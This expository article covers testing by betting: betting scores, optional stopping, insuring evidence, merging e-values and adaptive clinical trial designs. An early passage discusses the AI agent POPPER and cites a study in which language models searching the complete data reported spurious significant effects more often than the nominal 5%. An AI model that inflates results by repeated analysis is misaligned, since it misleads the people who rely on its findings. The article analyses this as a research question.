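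Huang and colleagues warn that a low error rate doesn't guarantee that most accepted claims are true. If POPPER tested 1,000 claims, of which 100 were true, and accepted 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, roughly its measured rates, it would accept 60 true claims and 90 false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest using the betting scores to control the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted claims that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) takes this approach with an AI that proposes successive tests of another AI's behaviour, and contrasts this with POPPER, which tests one hypothesis at a time.

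#### Were POPPER's bets fair?

Huang and colleagues explicitly require each bet to be fair given the data that POPPER has already used. To help ensure this, they limit the model that designs the experiments to the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, along with the earlier p-values. The model therefore can't look through the data for a pattern and then propose a test of it.

The main null hypothesis must also imply the null hypothesis that each experiment tests. Suppose the claim is that a gene regulates interleukin-2, and POPPER tests whether the gene is more active in immune cells. The gene might be more active there for some other reason, and POPPER would then win its bet even though the main null hypothesis was true. A separate model screens out such experiments, and without this screening the error rates rose to between 13% and 34%. The screening is imperfect. The model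 rated 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly relevant, while three of the researchers approved only 77%.

Using the same records twice can also make a bet unfair. In the extreme case, POPPER would get a p-value of 0.01, multiply its capital by 5, then run the same test again and multiply by 5 again. It would end up with 25 times its starting capital and no new evidence from the second test. POPPER is designed to avoid redundant experiments, but two different tests of the same people's data can still give related p-values.

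A third risk is that the model running the experiment sees the data. It inspects and prepares them and chooses a statistical test to suit them, so it could in principle keep trying alternatives until a result is significant. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this in 128 failed runs, although the model often misinterpreted p-values. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which eleven language models each analysed 240 data sets with no treatment effect, revising their analysis over ten rounds. When the models could search the complete data, they reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, they did so in 5.4% to 7.9% of cases.

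POPPER seems to take a cautious approach to experiments that fail to run. In the example that ended with a capital of 30.78, the payoffs of the three completed experiments multiply to about 61, twice the final capital. A p-value of 1 would have halved the capital, so POPPER apparently counted the failed experiment as a lost bet. Ignoring that experiment would have been safe only if its failure was unrelated to what the data would have shown.

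The most serious doubt is whether the language model's training was independent of the data, as Huang and colleagues assume. POPPER's biological data come from well-known public databases, and a model trained on papers about them may have learned which genes go together. It could then propose experiments that are already likely to succeed, like the bettor whose colleague could see how the coin was about to land. The measured error rates can't rule this out because they come from scrambled data, where such knowledge is useless. The problem may be worse with more capable models, which may retain more from their training even if they write better tests.

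New data would remove this problem. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites POPPER as proof that AI systems can be set to try to refute scientific claims rather than support them, but notes that POPPER works entirely on static databases. If such a system specified its test before a laboratory ran the experiment, the model could not have learned the outcome from its training.

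## When to stop and what to report

Skeptic may stop after settling any bet and for any reason, but she must report the capital she holds when she stops, even if she once held more.

Suppose Skeptic, who had 5.56 after four days of betting against the weather forecaster, bets again on a fifth day. Forecaster again gives rain a probability of 0.8, and she again thinks 0.5 is right, so her bet pays 0.625 per unit if it rains. It rains, and her capital falls to 5.56 × 0.625 = 3.47. If she stops now, her betting score is 3.47. Shafer explains that she can't claim 5.56 because she kept betting and no longer has the money. He cites an anonymous 13th-century writer who made the earliest surviving calculation of the chances for three dice and warned that a losing gambler does not know how to quit.

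If she had stopped after the fourth day, she could have reported 5.56. The same five days of weather can lead to two different scores, depending on what she knew when she decided to stop. On the fourth evening, she would not have known whether it would rain the next day. To go back to 5.56 on the fifth evening, she would have to discard a bet because it lost.

Letting Skeptic claim her peak would also make her later bets unfair. Suppose she has 5.56 and stakes it all on a fair coin, ending up with 11.11 or nothing. If she could fall back on her peak, she could claim either 11.11 or 5.56, which is worth 8.33 on average, for a stake of only 5.56. The exaggeration grows with the number of bets. A Skeptic who starts with 1 and stakes everything on heads up to 20 times in a row has an expected final capital of 1, but her expected peak is 11. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across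 Filtrations*, show that the expected peak of a test martingale often grows without limit as the test goes on, even under the null hypothesis.

### What the peak can support

A tester who fixed her strategy in advance can make some use of the highest capital she reached. Shafer's statistician, for example, thinks that a supposedly fair coin lands tails nine times in ten. She starts with 1 and stakes all her capital on each toss, receiving 1.80 per unit staked on tails and 0.20 on heads. If she sees nine tails and then a head, she has 10.5 after four tosses, 198 after nine and 40 after ten. She could have stopped earlier, but after the tenth toss her score is 40, not 198.

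Because she had a complete strategy, Ville's inequality applies to her capital. If the coin is fair, her chance of ever reaching 198 was at most 1/198, or about 0.005, and she may report this number as a p-value. Under what Shafer calls the dynamic p-value principle, a tester who fixed a test martingale in advance may at any time treat 1 divided by her highest capital so far as a p-value. This p-value never rises as the test continues, so she never has to withdraw one she has reported.

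The Skeptic in the weather test improvised, so she can't directly turn her peak of 5.56 into a p-value of 0.18. She would first need one of the arguments that treat improvised bets as part of a complete strategy.

A p-value of 0.005 is weaker evidence than a betting score of 200. To score 200 with an all-or-nothing bet, a tester has to name an event of probability 0.005 in advance, and she gets nothing if it narrowly fails to happen. To get a p-value, she names only a test statistic in advance, and the result determines the event. If the p-value had been 0.02, she would have reported 0.02. Treating 1/p as a betting score would let her claim winnings from a bet she chose after seeing the result. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value is typically spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected value of 1/p is infinite, whereas a fair bet has an expected score of 1.

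So the statistician has to shrink 1/p before comparing it with a score. Shafer's rule, 1/√p − 1, turns her p-value of 1/198 into 13.1. After the tenth toss, her current capital of 40 is therefore better evidence than her peak of 198. If she had continued her strategy and the next two tosses had also been heads, her capital would have dropped to 1.6, and the peak would have been better evidence. She should choose in advance which of the two to report, because picking the larger afterwards exaggerates the evidence again.

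### Insurance against losing evidence

Skeptic may want to keep betting without risking everything she has won. The simplest way to do this is to stake less once she is ahead. If she had staked only half of her 5.56 on the fifth day, she would have finished with 4.51 instead of 3.47.

She can also guarantee herself an amount that depends on her peak capital. She divides her starting unit among several accounts and gives each a target. Each account copies her main bets until her main capital reaches that account's target, and then stops betting. Suppose she puts 0.5 in each of two accounts, with targets of 2 and 5. In the weather test, the first account stops on the second day, when each unit has become 3.33, and the second stops on the fourth day, when each unit has become 5.56. She then has 0.5 × 3.33 + 0.5 × 5.56 = 4.44, and she loses nothing when it rains on the fifth day.

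She must choose the targets before she starts, and they won't always suit the data so well. With targets of 2 and 10, she would still have been betting from the second account on the fifth day, and she would have finished with 3.40.

Whatever the weather, the targets of 2 and 5 guarantee her at least 1 if her main capital ever reaches 2, and at least 3.5 if it ever reaches 5. Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2018), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, the latest version of a paper from 2011, work out which guarantees of this kind are possible. Let y be the highest value that her main capital has reached, and let F be a function that never decreases as y grows. She can guarantee herself at least F(y) at all times if and only if

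∫₁^∞ F(y)/y² dy ≤ 1.

For the targets of 2 and 5, F(y) is 0 below 2, 1 between 2 and 5, and 3.5 from 5 upwards. The integral is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so the guarantee can't be improved at some values of y without weakening it at others.

The factor 1/y² comes from the probability distribution of the peak. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching y is at most 1/y. A Skeptic who repeatedly stakes everything on almost certain events can get as close as she likes to this limit for every y at once. Her peak then has a probability density of about 1/y², so the integral is the expected value of F at her peak. Since she pays 1 for the guarantee, its expected value can't exceed 1. If F(y) = y, the integral is infinite, so no finite stake could buy the right to keep the peak itself.

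*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) shows that the guarantee can never exceed the peak. Because F doesn't decrease, the part of the integral beyond y is at least F(y)/y. That part can't exceed 1, so F(y) is at most y.

A convenient choice is F(y) = ½√y, for which the integral is exactly 1. Skeptic achieves it by keeping half her money out of the betting and spreading the rest over a continuous range of targets. This function belongs to the family αy^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α preserves more of a large peak and less of a small one, as the table shows.

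| Peak of the main capital | Guarantee ½√y (α = 0.5) | Guarantee 0.1 × y^0.9 (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.56 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 398 |

These are minimum amounts, and Skeptic usually has more, because the accounts that haven't reached their targets still hold money. If she had used the accounts for ½√y in the weather test, she would have had about 2.1 after the fifth day, less than the 3.47 she had without insurance. The insurance would help in a long test where her capital rose to 10,000 and then collapsed. She can also insure only part of her money. If she leaves a share c uninsured, she finishes with c times her main capital plus (1 − c) times the insured amount.

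#### A Skeptic without a strategy

Shafer, Vovk and two colleagues had already proved a similar result for a Skeptic who follows a known strategy. Her strategy and the null hypothesis together determine the expected value of F at the highest capital she will ever reach. Recalculating this expected value after each outcome gives a sequence that behaves like the capital of someone making fair bets. The sequence starts at no more than 1 and never falls below F at the peak so far, because the final peak can't be lower than the current one. Someone whose bets keep their capital equal to the latest value in the sequence therefore has the insurance.

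This doesn't work for an improviser, because nobody knows how she will bet tomorrow, so the final peak has no expected value. Dawid and colleagues therefore add a fourth player, Rival Sceptic, who bets after Skeptic in each round but before Reality announces the outcome. He runs the accounts, copying Skeptic's announced bet in those that are still active and leaving the others alone. He needs to know only the bets she has already made, so the guarantee holds even if she makes up every bet as she goes. One person can play both parts. Rival Sceptic's final capital is an ordinary betting score because all his bets were fair.

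The same insurance functions turn p-values into betting scores. If we write p for 1/y, ½√y becomes 0.5/√p, the rule POPPER uses. Choe and Ramdas call these functions "adjusters" and show that every rule for turning p-values into scores corresponds to exactly one adjuster.

Insurance also helps when a tester follows many hypotheses at once. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) shows that a standard procedure for deciding which hypotheses to reject can fail to control false discoveries if the tester uses each hypothesis's peak. Replacing the peaks with their insured values restores control. The insured values never fall, so collecting more data cannot weaken the evidence against any hypothesis.

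### Several bets at once

Skeptic may also make several bets side by side, each with its own stake. As with separate studies, she must then report her total final capital divided by her total stake, not just the best result. Shafer applies this rule to all bets against the same forecaster, the same theory or closely related theories. He doesn't define "closely related", so a careful tester will list every bet that a reader might want to include.

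*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* describes a scientist looking for factors that influence some phenomenon. She tests 20 slightly different chemicals at the 5% level, and only the last gives a significant result. In betting terms, she paid $1 for each test, lost the first 19 bets and received $20 from the last. Her score is the $20 she received divided by the $20 she staked, which is 1, so she has no evidence. The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple tests, has the same effect because it multiplies her p-value of 0.05 by 20. For a single success in 20 bets to give her an overall score of 20, it would have to pay $400, which means testing each chemical at the 0.0025 level.

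Shafer thinks a score of 1 would be unfair to the experimenter if her first 19 experiments had been promising. Suppose she had made graded bets instead of all-or-nothing ones and reinvested her capital each time. If her capital had grown by a factor of 1.2 in each of the 20 experiments, her final score would be 1.2²⁰, or about 38, although no single result would attract attention. With a separate stake on each experiment, the same results would give her an average of only 1.2.

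Multiplying scores can exaggerate the evidence when several bets depend on the same data. Suppose two analysts each bet 1 unit on the same fair coin toss, with tickets that pay 2 on heads and 0 on tails. The product of their scores is 4 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected value is 2 instead of 1. The average of their scores is 2 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected value is still 1.

When nothing is known about how the scores depend on one another, averaging is essentially the only option. In *E-values* (2019), Vovk and Ruodu Wang proved that the simple average is the only useful rule among those that treat all scores alike. Wang (2024), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, extended the result to all rules. Suppose a rule turns scores u₁, …, u_K into a valid combined score no matter how they depend on one another. Then there are nonnegative weights w₀, w₁,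 …, w_K, adding up to 1, such that the combined score is never more than

w₀ + w₁u₁ + … + w_K u_K.

This is a weighted average of the scores and the number 1, where w₀ is the money that Skeptic keeps out of the bets. Every such average is valid, and no valid rule improves on it. In particular, no general rule can produce a combined score higher than both 1 and the best individual score. A product can, but only because the tester knows more about how the bets are related, for example that they are independent.

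Wang's proof uses advanced mathematics, but *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) gives a shorter one. Imagine the combined score as the height of a surface above the possible values of the individual scores. Whenever the individual scores each average 1 over a set of outcomes, the combined score must average at most 1 over the same set. So if we fill in the surface's dips to make a dome, the dome's height is at most 1 at the point where all the individual scores equal 1. Because a dome bulges upwards everywhere, we can lay a flat sheet over it with height 1 at that point. The height of this sheet is the weighted average of the individual scores.

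Averaging can still fail if the tester decides when to stop based on information that one of the tests ignores. Choe and Ramdas describe a portfolio manager who runs two tests of whether days of high volatility occur at random. The second test uses only a summary of the data, and its bets are fair only for someone who sees nothing else. They simulated 10,000 random sequences and stopped each one at the first run of five calm days, a pattern that the summary doesn't reveal. The second test's capital averaged 1.39 at that point, although the null hypothesis was true. To correct this, they apply an insurance function to the second test's peak before averaging it with the first test's capital.

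### How large is large?

Several scales describe betting scores in words. On the two that Shafer mentions, a score begins to matter at 4 or 5. Vovk and Wang use a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for Bayes factors, which are essentially the same as betting scores when the null hypothesis is simple. On that scale, evidence against the null hypothesis is barely worth mentioning up to 3.16, substantial up to 10, strong up to 31.6, very strong up to 100 and decisive above that.

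Readers used to p-values may want a way to convert them. Infinitely many rules are fair, and Shafer admits that he prefers 1/√p − 1 only because it is easy to remember and calculate. The table applies his rule to some common p-values and adds Jeffreys's description of each result.

| p-value | 1/p | 1/√p − 1 | Jeffreys's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.16 | barely worth mentioning |
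| 0.05 | 20 | 3.47 | substantial |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.0 | substantial |
| 0.005 | 200 | 13.1 | strong |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 30.6 | strong |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 999 | decisive |

Skeptic's score after five days happens to equal 3.47, the score Shafer assigns to a p-value of 0.05. He assigns a score of 9 to a p-value of 0.01. Jeffreys's rule of thumb gives 3.16 and 10 for the same p-values, and Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, notes how well the two sets of scores agree.

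The agreement doesn't make either rule correct. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) points out that the relation between the two scales depends on the probability distribution of the bet's payoff, which the tester may not know. If she knows nothing about it, she has to require a score of 20 to keep her type I error probability at 5%. If the payoff's probability density only decreases or has a single peak, a score of 10 is enough.

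The conversion also can't be undone exactly. A tester may turn a p-value of 0.05 into a score of 3.47, but if she starts from a score of 3.47, the p-value she can safely report is 1/3.47, or about 0.29, by Markov's inequality. Each conversion loses some evidence, so it is better to report the score itself and use the p-value scale only as a rough comparison.

### A model report

For a study with a single bet, Shafer says the tester should report, before the outcome, what she will observe, the null hypothesis, the bet, the alternative it implies and the implied target. Afterwards she should add the outcome and the score. An improviser can report the same things for each round, along with her reason for stopping and any parallel bets. She may mention her peak as part of the test's history, as long as she doesn't present it as the score.

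She should also be careful about claiming support for her own alternative. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with computer-generated random bits that an ordinary zip program can compress. The program could hardly ever shorten a sequence of independent fair coin tosses by much. Each bit it saves doubles the score against randomness, so saving 10 bits gives a score of 1,024. The zip program implies an alternative distribution, but that distribution is only a tool for detecting patterns, and nobody would conclude that it produced the bits.

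A report on the five-day weather test might read as follows:

> From Monday to Friday, I tested the probabilities that Forecaster announced each morning for rain or temperature at the airport. I chose each bet after seeing that day's forecast and all earlier outcomes, with no plan for later bets or for the length of the test. I started with 1 unit, added no money and staked all my capital every day. My capital after each day was 1.67, 3.33, 2.22, 5.56 and 3.47, and the last figure is my betting score against the five forecasts taken together. I made no other bets against this forecaster, and I stopped because I was going on holiday. I bet mostly on the suspicion that Forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain. The implied targets of my bets were 1.09, 1.11, 1.37, 1.25 and 1.25. The attached record gives each forecast, the payoff for every possible outcome, the time I placed the bet and the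 result. I consider this weak evidence against the forecasts, roughly comparable to a p-value of 0.05. I don't claim an error rate for my method of betting, or that my own probabilities were right. Anyone who wants to continue the test can start from 3.47.

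## What happens to a fixed test when the study is continued

In the 1930s, Joseph Rhine's laboratory at Duke University tested people for extrasensory perception by asking them to guess cards. According to Shafer, the experimenters worked with each subject until the success rate looked statistically significant, then moved on to the next. They summarized the results by combining the subjects' z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard errors by which a result exceeds what chance would produce.

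Suppose each card shows one of five symbols, so someone who is guessing is right 20% of the time. In 100 guesses she can expect 20 hits, with a standard error of 4, so 28 hits give her a z-score of 2. If she hasn't reached 2 by then, she can keep guessing, and she is certain to reach it eventually. The usual way to combine z-scores is to add them and divide by the square root of the number of subjects. Four subjects who all stop at 2 therefore have a combined z-score of 4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003. A laboratory that lets each subject continue until she reaches 2 will get this result even if no one has extrasensory perception.

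In 1938, the Duke mathematician Joseph Greenwood introduced the term "optional stopping" for this practice and looked for empirical corrections for it. William Feller's 1940 critique of the research brought the problem to the attention of mathematical statisticians. He suggested that some of the laboratory's results might have come from stopping at favourable moments.

### How much repeated looks raise the error rate

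Statisticians argued about optional stopping for decades before Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of its effect for several kinds of data in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces some of their figures, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives matching ones for trials that compare two treatments. The table assumes that the treatments are equally good, that the researchers test all the data collected so far at equally spaced intervals, and that they stop as soon as p is below 0.05.

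| Number of looks | Chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Ten tests on separate sets of data would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. Ten looks do so only 19% of the time because each look includes all the data from earlier looks.

The table applies to normally distributed measurements. For yes-or-no outcomes checked one at a time, the error rate rises more slowly, to 5.5% after 10 outcomes and 22.7% after 100. Someone who checks after every coin toss can't reject fairness until the sixth toss, because even five heads in a row have a two-sided p-value of 1/16.

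These figures are easy to misquote. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, says that five interim analyses raise the error rate to about 19%, but in Pocock's table five tests raise it to 14% and ten raise it to 19%.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. They tested the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped a trial if p was below 0.05. This led to the false conclusion that the app helped or did harm in 19.5% of trials by the tenth test and 37.6% by the hundredth, almost exactly as the 1969 calculations predict. A single test at 1,000 pupils per group was wrong 5.1% of the time. They also tried three betting strategies, rejecting the hypothesis of no effect when the capital reached 20. These were wrong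 in only about 2% of trials, partly because Ville's inequality allows for a test that never ends, while the simulated trials ended at 1,000 pupils per group.

Pocock's article reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, of which 34 had specified the number of patients in advance but 33 had analysed the results while the trial was running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock illustrates the danger of repeated analyses with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the researchers had planned five looks. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. To keep the overall error rate at 5% over five looks, each test needs a p-value below 0.0158, so Pocock calls the difference interesting but inconclusive. This correction works only if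 the researchers fix the number of looks in advance.

### A second study after a near miss

Keeping the studies separate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose researchers run one study and reject the null hypothesis if its p-value, p₁, is at most 0.05. Otherwise they run an independent second study and combine the two p-values by Fisher's method, which uses their product.

Under the null hypothesis, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the product of two of them is at most c with probability c(1 − ln c). This probability is 5% when c = 0.0087, so Fisher's method rejects at the 5% level if p₁ × p₂ is at most 0.0087.

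The researchers reject after the first study with probability 0.05. If they go on to the second, they reject when p₂ is at most 0.0087/p₁, and the probability of that is 0.0087/p₁. To get the total error rate, we add up these probabilities over all the values of p₁ that lead to a second study:

0.05 + ∫ from 0.05 to 1 of (0.0087/p₁) dp₁ = 0.05 + 0.0087 × ln 20 = 0.076.

Their error rate is therefore about 7.6%, although they used a 5% cut-off both times. Had they planned both studies and looked only at the product of the two p-values, they would not have rejected in some cases where the first p-value was below 0.05, because the second was too large. Instead, they reject as soon as the first p-value is below 0.05, so a second study can't reverse those rejections.

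The true rate also depends on what the researchers would have done after other results. Suppose p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08. Their product is 0.008, so researchers following any of the rules below would run both studies and reject the null hypothesis.

| Rule | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Always run both studies and use only the product | 5.0% |
| Reject at once if p₁ ≤ 0.05, otherwise run the second study | 7.6% |
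| The same, but give up if p₁ > 0.2 | 6.2% |
| Give up if p₁ > 0.2, otherwise run the second study and use only the product | 3.6% |

Researchers who never chose a rule can't know which error rate applies to their study. If they had chosen one in advance, they could have adjusted the cut-offs to bring the total error rate to 5%, as combination tests do.

In a similar case, experimenters analyse the planned number of experiments, find a p-value just above 0.05, work out how many they should have run, and run the rest. If they would have rejected the null hypothesis with a p-value just below 0.05, the first analysis has already used up the whole 5% chance of a false rejection, and any further chance to reject must take the total above 5%. The final analysis then needs an adjustment, although Ludbrook reports an argument that it does not.

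The uncertainty is greater with more studies and no stopping rule. Bather (1987), in *Stopping rules and observed significance levels*, imagines an investigator whose four comparisons gave p-values of 0.04, 0.15, 0.01 and 0.05. Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.0013. The investigator then admits that he kept running experiments until he thought he had enough evidence.

Bather asks what significance level the investigator could still defend. For a given alternative hypothesis, he imagines that the investigator meant to reject as soon as the likelihood ratio reached the value it finally had, however long that took. He works out the error rate of this rule and then looks for the alternative that makes it smallest. For m studies whose p-values have the product e^(−s), the smallest error rate is

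(s/(m − 1))^(m−1) × e^(m−1−s),

provided that m is at least 2 and s is greater than m − 1. For the four comparisons this gives 0.0046, about 3.5 times the value from Fisher's method. Two studies that just reach Fisher's 5% cut-off get 11%, which is more than 7.6% because this investigator might have gone on to a third study or a thirtieth. Both figures are optimistic, because Bather picks the most favourable alternative after seeing the results.

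### Bankruptcy and new stakes

A 5% test is a bet that pays 20 or nothing, so researchers who get p₁ = 0.10 in the first study have no money left. Their rule for the second study still lets them reject if p₂ is at most 0.087. A ticket that pays 20 in that case is worth 0.087 × 20 = 1.74, which they can't afford.

A ticket on the whole procedure, which pays 20 if the researchers reject after either study, is worth 20 × 0.076 = 1.52, but they paid 1 for it.

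If the researchers had committed from the start to testing the product of the two p-values, they would have been entitled to the 1.74 after the first study, because they would have given up the right to claim 20 immediately. A first p-value of 0.04, for example, would then have given them only 4.35, since the second study might still have produced a large p-value.

A bankrupt tester can put in another unit, but she has to count it as a second stake. If she loses the first 5% test and wins the second, her score is 20/2 = 10 instead of 20.

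Even 10 is too high if she added the second unit only because she had lost the first. Under the null hypothesis, she wins the first test with probability 0.05 and reports 20. With probability 0.95 × 0.05, she loses it, wins the second and reports 10. Her expected score is 1 + 0.475 = 1.475 instead of 1. If she keeps adding units until she wins a test, her expected score rises to 3.15.

She has to set aside the second stake before the first test to count it properly. Suppose she divides her unit into halves, one for each study. If she wins the first test and stops, she has 10 from the bet and 0.5 in reserve. If she loses the first and wins the second, she has 10. Her expected score is therefore 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.0475 × 10 = 1. To reach 20 with half a unit, she needs a bet that pays 40 times her stake, which means testing at the 2.5% level, as in the Bonferroni correction for two tests.

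Graded bets make a reserve unnecessary. Bather's investigator could have converted each p-value into a payoff of 0.5/√p as it arrived, without needing a stopping rule. His four payoffs would have been 2.5, 1.29, 5 and 2.24, which multiply to 36. Shafer's conversion, 1/√p − 1, would have given him 198. The large difference between the two products shows why he would have had to choose the conversion before seeing the results.

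Rhine's laboratory could also have passed its capital from one subject to the next. A ticket that pays 1.25 on a hit and 0.9375 on a miss is fair if hits have probability 0.2. A subject who reaches a z-score of 2 with 28 hits in 100 guesses multiplies the capital by about 5. A subject who needs 2,500 guesses to reach the same z-score, with 540 hits (21.6%), multiplies it by 0.0025, losing nearly all of it.

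### What each kind of commitment allows

Under Shafer's Principles 2 to 4, a tester can fix an event, a test variable or a test martingale in advance. Each principle includes the one before it as a special case, and all three measure evidence on the same scale.

The table applies them to the eight tosses from the beginning, which gave two heads, a tail and then five heads.

| Principle | What the tester fixes | What she may do after seeing data | Score |
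|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The event of seven or more heads in eight tosses | Check whether it happened | 28.4 |
| 3 | A payoff of 1.5 for each head times 0.5 for each tail, over eight tosses | Report the payoff, large or small | 8.5 |
| 4 | The 1.50/0.50 ticket on every toss | Report her capital after any toss, and stop there | 8.5 |

Under Principle 2, the event had probability 9/256, so the score is 256/9, or 28.4. Six heads would have scored 0 under Principle 2 and 2.8 under Principle 3. Under Principle 3, the tester accepts a lower score for a striking result so that the score reflects how striking the result was.

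Neither principle covers a tester who commits to a result that depends on all eight tosses but runs out of time after five. Under Principle 4, she has a capital of 2.5 at that point and may report it.

Principle 4 permits the tester to stop after any toss because the capital she reports is the value of a test martingale she specified before the experiment. She may also build a stopping rule into the martingale beforehand by having it stay constant once the rule's condition is met.

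If she changes her bets, this is no longer true. After the first three tosses she has 1.125. Suppose she now thinks the coin is more biased than she expected and switches to a ticket that pays 1.80 on heads and 0.20 on tails. After five more tosses, all heads, she has 21.3. Her new bets were fair, but 21.3 is not a value of the test martingale she specified, so it doesn't count as evidence under Principle 4. If she had specified a martingale that switches tickets after a tail, Principle 4 would have covered the same bets. Since she didn't, she needs Principle 5, which permits improvisation.

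A fixed test can sometimes become a test martingale. Shafer shows that a tester who bets toss by toss can reproduce any single bet on the whole sequence by keeping her capital equal to the expected payoff given the tosses so far. For the bet on seven or more heads, her capital would be 3.1 after two heads and 0.89 after the tail. It would then double with each further head until it reached 28.4. A tester who adopts this martingale before the first toss may stop early and keep her current capital. She still loses everything after a second tail, because seven heads are then impossible.

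### When a fixed test is the better choice

A fixed test is a good choice if nobody will test the hypothesis again. Shafer gives the example of a factory that tests a widget and either sells it or sends it back for rework. The tester has no reason to save capital for later. She wants the highest chance of detecting a fault, subject to a limit on false alarms.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to achieve this. Let P be the null hypothesis, Q the alternative and α the permitted error rate. The tester has to choose a set of outcomes that will lead her to reject P, and its probability under P may not exceed α. Each outcome y that she includes uses up P(y) of this allowance and adds Q(y) to the test's power, the probability of rejecting P if Q is true. She therefore includes outcomes in order of Q(y)/P(y), highest first, until she has used up the allowance. Any other set with the same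 probability under P replaces some of these outcomes with ones that have lower ratios, so it can't have more power. (If the outcomes are discrete, she may not be able to use exactly α.)

Shafer also shows that no graded bet is more likely to reach 1/α than the best all-or-nothing bet. For any fair bet, there is an all-or-nothing bet that pays exactly 1/α whenever the original pays at least that much, and 0 otherwise. This bet never pays more than the original, so it costs no more, and it reaches 1/α in the same cases.

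A fixed test can have much more power than a Kelly bet. In one of Shafer's examples, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 0 under the null hypothesis and 20 under the alternative. The best 5% test rejects when the measurement is above 16.4, and its power is 64%. The Kelly bet reaches 20 only if the measurement is at least 25, which has a probability of 31% under the alternative. The fixed test's cut-off is also the same for every positive mean, so the tester doesn't have to guess how large the effect is.

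If a researcher plans two such measurements from the start and tests their sum, her power rises to 88%. A Kelly bettor has a 64% chance of holding at least 20 after both, so the bettor needs two measurements to match the fixed test's power with one.

Patra and Jha found a similar gap when they gave their reading app a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A fixed test planned for 200 pupils per group detected the effect in 52% of trials, while the three betting strategies had detected it in 17% to 21% by that point. By 1,000 pupils per group, the betting strategies had detected it in 89% to 95% of trials, and the district could look at the results as often as it liked.

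The comparison changes if the hypothesis is likely to be tested again. Suppose the measurement in Shafer's example is 16, just short of the cut-off. The fixed tester has lost everything, but the Kelly bettor has 3.3, which she can stake on another experiment, even one that nobody has thought of yet.

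## Pre-specified designs that allow unplanned changes

A researcher who runs a fixed test and just misses the cut-off has used up her allowance for false positives, so she can't add another experiment. Adaptive designs avoid this problem without using the language of betting. They let researchers change the later stages of a trial in ways they never anticipated and still keep the overall error rate at 5%. Brannath and Fischer trace these designs back more than 30 years and prove that they are mathematically equivalent to betting tests.

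### How much error probability is left

These designs rely on the conditional error function A, the type I error probability still available after the first stage, which averages at most α under the null hypothesis. Let ψ be 1 if the second-stage test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers may choose any test with E(ψ | A) ≤ A under the null hypothesis, because then

P(rejection) = E(ψ) = E(E(ψ | A)) ≤ E(A) ≤ α.

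Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne's combination tests (1994) are one way to construct A. The researchers summarize each stage by its own p-value and decide in advance how to combine the two. With Fisher's 5% cut-off of 0.0087 for the product, the conditional error is 0.0087/p₁. (If p₁ is itself 0.0087 or less, the conditional error is 1, and they can reject without a second stage.)

Suppose p₁ is 0.08. The conditional error is 0.0087/0.08, or about 0.109, so the researchers may test their second-stage data at the 10.9% level. They can triple the number of patients, recruit at other hospitals or switch to a different test statistic. The second p-value must be calculated from the new data alone. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that this p-value is at or below any level u must also be at most u, whatever p₁ was.

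| First p-value | Conditional error | Conditional error divided by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0087 or less | 1 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.435 | 8.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.174 | 3.48 |
| 0.08 | 0.109 | 2.18 |
| 0.174 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.35 |

The last column shows the researchers' capital. When p₁ = 0.08, the first stage increases it from 1 to 2.18. In the second stage, they bet all of it on an event with probability 0.109. If the event happens, their capital is multiplied by 9.2, to 20; otherwise they lose it all. A first p-value of 0.174 leaves the capital at 1, and any higher value reduces it.

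Researchers can also build in early decisions. If they agree to give up whenever p₁ is above 0.5, they save enough error probability to reject immediately whenever p₁ is at most 0.0233, with the same cut-off of 0.0087 for the product. The total is

0.0233 + 0.0087 × ln(0.5/0.0233) = 0.05.

This calculation assumes that they really do give up. If they continue after a p₁ above 0.5, their error rate rises to 5.6%.

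### Changing an ordinary trial midway

Researchers using a combination test must at least anticipate that there will be two stages. Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer removed this requirement in articles published in 2001 and 2004. Their conditional rejection probability principle starts from any conventional test at level α, including one with planned interim analyses. At any point, even one chosen in light of the data, the researchers can calculate the probability, under the null hypothesis and given the results so far, that the original test would reject. They may then replace the rest of the trial with any other test whose probability of a false rejection is at most this value. On average, the conditional probability equals the error rate of the original test, so the proof above still applies.

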